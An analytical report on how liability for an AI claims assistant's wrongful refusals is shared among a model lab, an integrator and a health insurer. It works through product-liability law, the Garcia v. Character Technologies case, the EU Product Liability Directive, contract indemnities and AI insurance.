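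### When a lab answers as a component supplier

The lab usually supplies one component of a system that somebody else designs. American law holds a component's supplier liable in two situations. The first is when the component itself is defective and causes the harm. The second is when the supplier takes a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration makes the product defective and causes the harm.

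A supplier of general-purpose parts cannot study every product its customers design, which is the main reason for limiting its liability. DuPont, for example, sold Teflon to Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont. In 1996 a federal appeals court ruled for DuPont because Teflon was safe for many uses and Vitek had designed the implants. DuPont had also warned Vitek that it did not make the material for medical use.

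Labs could make a similar argument, although they know more about their customers' plans than DuPont, judging by its warning, seems to have wanted to know. Anthropic's usage policy sets conditions for using its models to decide insurance claims, so the company foresaw that use. The same conditions also help Anthropic, because they amount to a warning against denying a claim without human review.

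*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) proposes that courts adapt component-supplier law to AI. It lists factors such as each firm's expertise, its part in the harm, whether it should have foreseen the use, and the stage at which a safety measure would be most efficient. In the insurer's case, the integrator could have removed outdated letters cheaply before training, while only the lab could correct a general tendency to misread medical notes.

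The result depends on how the firms customised the model. If the integrator only wrote a prompt, the lab sold the same model it sells to everyone and probably took no part in the design. A model that follows a bad instruction to refuse incomplete claims is working as intended. The policyholder would have to show that the model itself was defective, for instance because it often misread ordinary medical terms. That would be difficult because the lab sells the model for thousands of purposes and expressly does not promise that it will be accurate.

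Fine-tuning on the lab's platform strengthens the case against the lab, since its computers carry out the training. But an automated service that treats every customer alike is weak evidence of substantial participation, particularly if the customer chose all the examples. The policyholder's case would improve if the lab's engineers had selected letters for the training or advised on how strict the assistant should be. She might also argue that the original model was defective because training on harmless examples could undo its safety behaviour, which Qi and colleagues observed in GPT-3.5 Turbo. No court appears to have decided that point.

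When the lab's own engineers write the prompt and connect the claims database, it has plainly taken part in the integration. Which company employed them is a harder issue. Courts normally treat a subsidiary as separate from its owner, so OpenAI would not be liable for the OpenAI Deployment Company's mistakes merely because it controls that company. The policyholder would do better to show that OpenAI's own staff did some of the work, or that OpenAI supplied a defective model.

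### Google and the Character.AI chatbot

The closest American test of these rules involved a consumer chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots on the company's app, Character.AI.

Garcia's case against Google relied on the company's unusual history with the app. According to her complaint, the app's founders developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left and built Character.AI, and Google later supplied the start-up's computing power. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the start-up's model, and rehired both founders.

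In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in the Middle District of Florida allowed Garcia to sue Google as a component manufacturer. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app itself, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computers. The app's use of technology similar to Google's LaMDA would not have been enough, because Google had made that technology public. The judge contrasted Google's alleged role with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats together with the carmaker but had not substantially participated in the finished car.

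The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Such a claim requires actual knowledge of the wrong, and Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models. Routine business services do not count as substantial help, but Garcia described services that Google had tailored to one customer. An integrator that rents a standard model from a cloud host gets a much more routine service, so the ruling is less of a threat to ordinary hosts than to a lab that builds a system with a client.

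These findings concerned whether Garcia's allegations, if true, could support a claim. The judge was also "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, which left the defendants free to argue the point again. Google told Law360 that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

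In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). As a result, nobody had to prove which account was right, and the component-supplier theory never reached a jury or an appeals court.

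Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). People with claims against a small AI company have reason to look for a richer supplier to sue, as the patients with jaw implants did.

### The EU's new product liability rules

European claimants will soon have a clearer way to sue the firms further up the chain. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules dating from 1985. It covers products that firms put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026, a start date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved one day earlier. An assistant that went into service before then stays under the old rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

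The new Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems that customers use online, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

More than one firm can be the manufacturer. The definition that DataGuidance quotes includes anyone who develops a product, has one designed, puts their name on it or develops it for their own use. The integrator developed the claims assistant and the insurer had it designed, so a policyholder could probably sue both.

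The lab could be liable as a component manufacturer if its model was defective and made the assistant defective. Under the Directive, a component manufacturer is not liable if it can show that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. The American rule is similar. The lab could use this defence if outdated letters caused the refusals, but not if its original model misread medical terms.

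A firm also becomes a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control. Broadly, the change must raise the risk and alter the product's performance or purpose in a way the maker did not foresee when it assessed the risks. DataGuidance notes that a software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification. An ordinary system prompt may not, since labs expect customers to write one.

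Liability is harder to assign when a model has been fine-tuned. The Directive treats changes that the original maker authorises as within the maker's control. A lab that approves a fine-tuning job and runs it on its own platform may therefore struggle to argue that the integrator's changes ended the lab's responsibility. The integrator could still be liable as the assistant's developer.

If several firms are liable for the same damage, the policyholder can claim the full amount from any of them. Their contracts cannot limit what they owe her. The firm that pays can seek reimbursement from the others under national law, though a manufacturer may agree in advance not to seek it from a small software supplier.

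The Directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order a firm to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the firm refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Both rules would help a policyholder, who has no access to the prompt or the tuned model.

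The Directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify by themselves. Someone who paid for a scan after a wrongful refusal could not recover the cost of the scan, but someone who became seriously ill without it might recover for the illness. Companies cannot claim. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove carelessness in AI cases outside these limits.

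Firms will probably also argue that a misleading answer is information and not a defective product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper did not become a defective product by printing health advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours, when the author had meant minutes. The new Directive's preamble repeats that information is not a product. The policyholder would reply that the fault lies in the software that decided her claim, and that the letter only reported the result. Her argument seems stronger than the firms' for an assistant that decides claims, but it would be less convincing for a chatbot that only gave her poor advice.

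### California's bar on blaming the machine

A California statute would now rule out Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for itself. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI did so autonomously. This covers the lab as developer, the integrator as modifier and the insurer as user.

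AB 316 bars the integrator from blaming the assistant for acting by itself, an excuse that would leave the policyholder with nobody to sue. The law does not create a new right to sue or settle which firm should pay. The policyholder still needs a valid claim against each firm, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The integrator, for example, can blame the insurer's letters or the lab's model.

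### How much weight the cases carry

A lawyer advising the policyholder would give these cases very different weight. The table shows what each one decided and how she might use it.

| Case or law | How far it went | Use to a policyholder |
|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v Air Canada | Final small-claims decision, not binding in other cases | Persuasive against an insurer whose chatbot misinforms her |
| Munich ruling on Google | Interim injunction, with an appeal announced | Supports an order to stop false statements, not a claim for damages |
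| Mobley v Workday | Rulings on the allegations and a preliminary group, no finding of liability | Limited outside employment law |
| Amazon cases in California | Appeals court rulings that bind the state's trial courts | Might help after an injury, if software counts as a product |
| Amazon case in Texas | State Supreme Court ruling that binds the state's courts | Helps resellers and cloud hosts more than it helps her |
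| Amazon case in Pennsylvania | Withdrawn ruling, then a settlement | None as a precedent |
| Philips coffee machine | Court of Justice ruling on the 1985 rules | Strong support for suing a firm that brands a product, if she was injured |
| Garcia v Character Technologies | Ruling on the allegations, then a settlement | A model for pleading a claim against a closely involved lab |
| Product Liability Directive | Legislation for products put on the market or into service from 9 December 2026 | Could reach all three firms after an injury |
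| AB 316 | California statute in force | Removes one defence from every firm she sues |

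## Following one loss through the contracts

A court can decide which firm pays the policyholders, but how much that firm can recover from the others depends on the contracts. Suppose the assistant's wrongful refusals cause a $5 million loss. Of this, $3 million is compensation to policyholders. The health insurer spends another $1 million reopening claims and repairing the assistant, and loses $1 million of business when employers move their staff to other plans.

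The health insurer pays the integrator $2 million a year. The integrator holds the account with the lab, which charges it $300,000 a year. The client contract caps the integrator's liability at one year's fees and excludes lost business.

### The assumptions behind the sums

This example assumes that the integrator broke the client contract, for instance by training the model on letters without checking them as promised, but did nothing bad enough to remove the liability cap. It also assumes that every firm can pay what it owes and that nobody has insurance, and it leaves out legal costs. In the example, the firms can recover money from one another only through their contracts, although many legal systems also let a defendant seek a contribution from others liable for the same harm.

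The compensation counts as a direct loss, meaning one that follows naturally from the breach. But if the contract also excluded indirect losses and an arbitrator classed the compensation as indirect, the health insurer could claim only the $1 million repair bill.

### If the policyholders sue the health insurer

The health insurer pays the $3 million, which brings its total loss to $5 million. It cannot claim the lost business, and the cap limits its claim for the remaining $4 million to $2 million. It therefore bears $3 million itself. The cap would not have mattered if the compensation had been $1 million or less, but the insurer bears every dollar of compensation above that.

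The integrator pays $2 million and may try to recover some of it from the lab. It would have to show that the lab broke a promise, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises accurate answers. Anthropic also excludes consequential losses, and could argue that this exclusion covers what a customer owes its own client. Even a successful claim would be capped at $300,000. The integrator therefore bears between $1.7 million and $2 million of the loss, and the lab bears the rest.

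### If the policyholders sue the lab

Policyholders would probably need more than a financial loss to win against the lab, so suppose the refusals delayed treatment and made some of them seriously ill, and a court orders the lab to pay the same $3 million. Assume also the lab's terms resemble OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, so the account holder must indemnify the lab without a cap.

The integrator reimburses the lab $3 million. It also owes the health insurer the $1 million repair bill, which is well below the cap in the client contract. In total, the integrator bears $4 million, the health insurer bears its $1 million of lost business, and the lab bears nothing.

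The refusals and the total loss are the same in both cases, but the integrator pays at least twice as much because the policyholders chose a different defendant. The integrator's cap limits only what the health insurer can claim. The integrator could protect itself by having the health insurer agree to reimburse any amount paid to the lab that takes the integrator's total above $2 million. That would cost the health insurer $2 million in this example, so it would have good reason to refuse or ask for a lower price.

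An indemnity can also be expensive when the lab wins, because the customer still has to pay for the defence. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer chooses the lawyers and runs the case, though Anthropic can reasonably reject a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing. A small integrator could therefore have to manage a lawsuit about the inner workings of a model it cannot inspect.

### Changing one fact at a time

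The table shows how much of the $5 million loss each party bears, in millions of dollars. It assumes that the lab kept its promises, so it leaves out the possible $0.3 million recovery. The first Anthropic row changes the lab's terms, and the second also adds a breach of the lab's usage policy.

| Change | Health insurer, if sued | Integrator | Lab | Health insurer, if the lab is sued | Integrator | Lab |
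|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Health insurer holds the account | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic's terms, policy followed | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Anthropic's terms, policy broken | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Integrator insolvent and pays nothing | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrator's cap raised to $4 million | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If the health insurer holds the account, it has to indemnify the lab. It can then claim that payment and the repair bill from the integrator, but only up to $2 million. Which firm the policyholders sue no longer affects the result. An engineer who opens the account to build a prototype could therefore move $2 million of risk from one firm to the other.

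A policy breach doesn't change who bears the loss under terms like OpenAI's, because the indemnity already covers claims related to the customer's application. Under Anthropic's terms, a breach can shift $3 million of the loss from the lab to the integrator. The table assumes that the policyholders' claim does not otherwise count as "related to" the customer's inputs. If the claim does count, the integrator owes the $3 million even without a breach.

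The breach might be the health insurer's fault, for instance because it supplied too few people to review refusals. The integrator could then try to recover the money under the client contract, if that contract required the health insurer to supply the reviewers.

Insolvency is the only change in the table that leaves the lab with a loss under terms like OpenAI's, and the indemnity could itself cause the insolvency. Suppose the integrator has $2.5 million in assets. If policyholders sue the health insurer, the integrator owes $2 million and can pay it. If they sue the lab, the integrator owes $4 million, including $3 million to the lab, and can't pay in full. If the two creditors share the assets in proportion to their claims, the lab receives about $1.9 million and bears a loss of about $1.1 million, while the health insurer bears about $1.4 million.

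Raising the cap to $4 million lets the health insurer recover all its direct losses. A higher cap would add nothing, because the remaining $1 million is lost business. To recover that, the health insurer would also have to negotiate a change to the exclusion.

### What ordinary business insurance covers

Insurance can move some of the loss to a company outside the chain. Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so insurers sometimes covered AI errors without having priced the risk. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this "silent AI" cover to the situation with hacking twenty years ago. Insurers responded by excluding hacking from ordinary policies and selling separate cyber insurance.

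The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most American general liability policies are based. In January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Its *Exclusion* (2025) for personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation, removes cover for any such injury "arising out of" generative AI. The form defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses. A companion form does the same for bodily injury and property damage under product liability policies. Neither form distinguishes between a firm that built the AI and one that only used it.

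Big “I”’s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk expected insurers to adopt the exclusions quickly. General liability insurance does not normally cover purely financial losses, so the exclusions would hardly matter if the policyholders lost only money. They could matter a lot if the refusals made people ill, which is also when policyholders have the best chance of suing the integrator or the lab.

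The integrator is more likely to rely on errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers losses caused by mistakes in professional work. The law firm Fenwick notes that technology E&O policies could cover liability for software errors, but that insurers clarifying their position on AI now exclude it more often than they expressly cover it. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through both general liability and E&O policies.

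E&O policies also commonly exclude liability that a firm took on only by contract. The integrator's $3 million debt to the lab may fall under that exclusion, so its largest loss could be uninsured even if the policy never mentions AI. Cyber insurance is unlikely to cover that loss, because it mainly covers events such as hacks and data breaches, and nobody hacked the claims assistant. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) does report changes to cyber policies prompted by AI agents.

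*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations where the researchers could identify a position, insurers claimed to cover 53%, excluded 20% and left the rest unclear. The broadest exclusion they found was W. R. Berkley's, filed in late 2025 for E&O and two kinds of management liability insurance. The researchers relied on public materials, including marketing, rather than signed policies, so they treat the 53% as an upper limit.

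### Insurance written for AI errors

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold insurance against AI errors since 2018. Its aiSure product backs an AI supplier's promise to compensate clients for financial losses or legal liabilities caused by the AI. Munich Re considers this cover suited to frequent, fairly small losses, and a series of wrongly refused claims fits that description fairly well. According to Munich Re, one supplier uses aiSure to back a model that helps credit unions decide whether to lend.

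In February 2026 Munich Re and Mosaic, a specialist insurer, began offering AI suppliers up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars in cover (Mixides (2026), *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). The policy pays when a system misses an accuracy target agreed in advance (The Royal Gazette, *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads*).

Suppose the integrator had promised the health insurer up to $4 million if the assistant missed its target, separately from the usual cap, and had insured the full amount. If the policyholders sued the health insurer, the health insurer would still bear its $1 million of lost business. The integrator's insurer would pay the other $4 million, less any part the integrator had agreed to bear.

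The firms would have to choose the accuracy target carefully. If they measured the assistant against the health insurer's past decisions, an assistant that had learned to apply a rule the insurer had since dropped would score well. The policy might then pay nothing, even though thousands of refusals were wrong. To avoid this, claims handlers would need to decide the test cases afresh under the current rules.

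A client firm can also buy its own cover. Munich Re gives the example of a bank that wants to replace its property valuers with AI models. The bank's professional indemnity insurance had protected it against overvaluations, but the bank worries about inaccurate models. A health insurer that replaces claims handlers with an assistant should likewise check whether its existing insurance covers the assistant's errors.

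Leung and colleagues also list newer specialists, including Armilla, with limits of up to $25 million, and AIUC, with up to $50 million. Limits that high would cover the $5 million loss. Buyers that add AI to an existing policy may get much less cover. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, finds that these extensions typically come with conditions or lower limits.

Prices are harder to establish. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts typical technology E&O premiums at 0.3% to 3% of the policy's limit, or $12,000 to $120,000 a year for $4 million of cover. AI-specific cover could cost more because insurers have few past claims to base prices on. Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the research.

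### When many clients use the same model

Insurers rely on most of their customers not claiming at the same time. Leung and colleagues argue that this assumption may fail when customers depend on a few labs, because one faulty update could cause losses for all of those customers at once.

If an insurer covers 100 integrators, each with a 1% chance of a $4 million loss in a given year, it will pay $4 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, five or more will occur in about one year in 290. If every loss comes from the same fault in a shared model, the average is unchanged, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $400 million at once.

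Leung and colleagues found no public product designed to cover such losses when they accumulate across many customers. They suggest several remedies, including using more than one lab, pooled reinsurance and a government guarantee. An integrator can switch labs without waiting for a new insurance market, but it has to test its system on the second lab's model before it needs to switch.

### Making each firm disprove its share

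Under the contracts, how much of the loss a firm bears depends more on its bargaining power than on its contribution to the fault. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests an alternative modelled on Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste. Each firm that contributed to a harmful system would owe a share of the compensation unless it could prove otherwise. Hilbert would base the shares on how specifically each firm's decisions shaped the output and whether it could have foreseen the harm.

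Suppose, for simplicity, that a law presumed equal shares of the $3 million, so each firm owed $1 million. The lab could replay the refused claims on its original model. If that model approved them, the lab would owe nothing and the other two firms would owe $1.5 million each. The law would also have to restrict indemnities, or a lab that failed to disprove its share could pass that share to the integrator.

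The firm with the best evidence could escape liability, leaving the others to pay for faults they could not disprove. For example, once a model has been retired, the lab may be the only firm that can still run it to test a claim.

Hilbert argues for shifting the burden of proof because people harmed by AI have even less access to the evidence. This is a convincing reason to protect policyholders, but it doesn't make the division between the firms fair. Requiring the lab to run replay tests when another firm asks would help make it fairer.

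Hilbert also mentions compensation funds, such as the American fund for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund could pay policyholders without a long dispute about the prompt. Trout warns that funds financed by a fixed levy do nothing to encourage care, because a careless firm pays the same rate as a careful one. Such funds would also need strict regulation.

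### Making liability follow control

Liability could instead fall on whichever firm controls the layer of the AI system that failed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an economic reason for a similar division: the firm that can reduce harm most cheaply should bear the loss. If several firms can reduce the harm, any that bears none of the loss will probably spend too little on prevention. In the worked example, the lab often pays nothing even though only the lab can correct the original model.

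The staged tests could determine each party's share of the loss. Suppose the finished assistant wrongly refuses 45 of 1,000 valid claims, and the original model alone wrongly refuses 8. The lab's share of the $3 million would be 8/45, or about $530,000. That is nearly twice what the lab earns from the account in a year, so it would have a much stronger reason to investigate.

When layers interact, the blame this calculation assigns to each one depends on the order of the tests. The Shapley value, a standard solution in economics, averages each layer's contribution over every possible order. If the refusals required both the prompt and the fine-tuning, each layer would get half the blame. But this method measures only the effect of a change and doesn't account for how careful the firm was, so a firm that wrote an ordinary formatting instruction could owe as much as one that trained the model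 on letters it never read.

Control is also hard to enforce across company boundaries. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for AI applications, places the most common break in accountability between the application and the lab's model. The firm using the application has no authority over the lab, but it can choose another model or rely on its contract or on regulation.

Supporters can reply that putting the whole burden on the firm nearest the customer widens the gap between responsibility and control. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, notes that some firms that serve customers directly lack the access or power to fix every risk. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that labs can handle some risks in the model more reliably than individual application developers can on their own.

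A law could also let policyholders recover their full loss from the health insurer first and leave the firms to argue afterwards about how to divide it. Labs are unlikely to agree to this voluntarily because, as Leung and colleagues observe, they will not accept open-ended liability for every system built on their models.

### Requiring firms to buy insurance

Compulsory insurance would help when the firm that owes the money cannot pay. It might also make firms more careful. *Operational Agency* (2026) predicts that insurers will act as private regulators by auditing AI systems and refusing to cover unsafe designs.

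Trout is sceptical of a broad insurance requirement covering both labs and the many firms that use their models. Insurers would spread their attention over many small policies, and might wait for claims before studying the risks closely. The largest AI companies could avoid outside scrutiny by insuring themselves through subsidiaries. Trout prefers to require only the leading labs to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of cover each for specified catastrophes. That cover would not apply to a $5 million loss from wrongful refusals.

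Even a well-designed requirement depends on whether insurers can judge the risk. Trout discusses an objection by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risks of individual AI companies. Trout replies that insurers can still make cover conditional on specific precautions and base prices on a company's size and industry. This seems reasonable for integrators, since an insurer doesn't need to understand a model's weights to check whether a firm tests its updates. But size and industry alone would not distinguish a careful integrator from a careless one.

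Trout judges compulsory insurance mainly by whether it prevents harm, but a health insurer whose integrator is bankrupt cares more about being paid. Suppose the law had required the integrator to carry $4 million of cover. If policyholders sued the health insurer, the cap in the client contract would still limit its recovery to $2 million, so it would bear $3 million instead of $5 million. If they sued the lab instead, the policy could reimburse the lab's $3 million and the $1 million repair bill in full, but only if it covered liabilities the integrator had accepted by contract.
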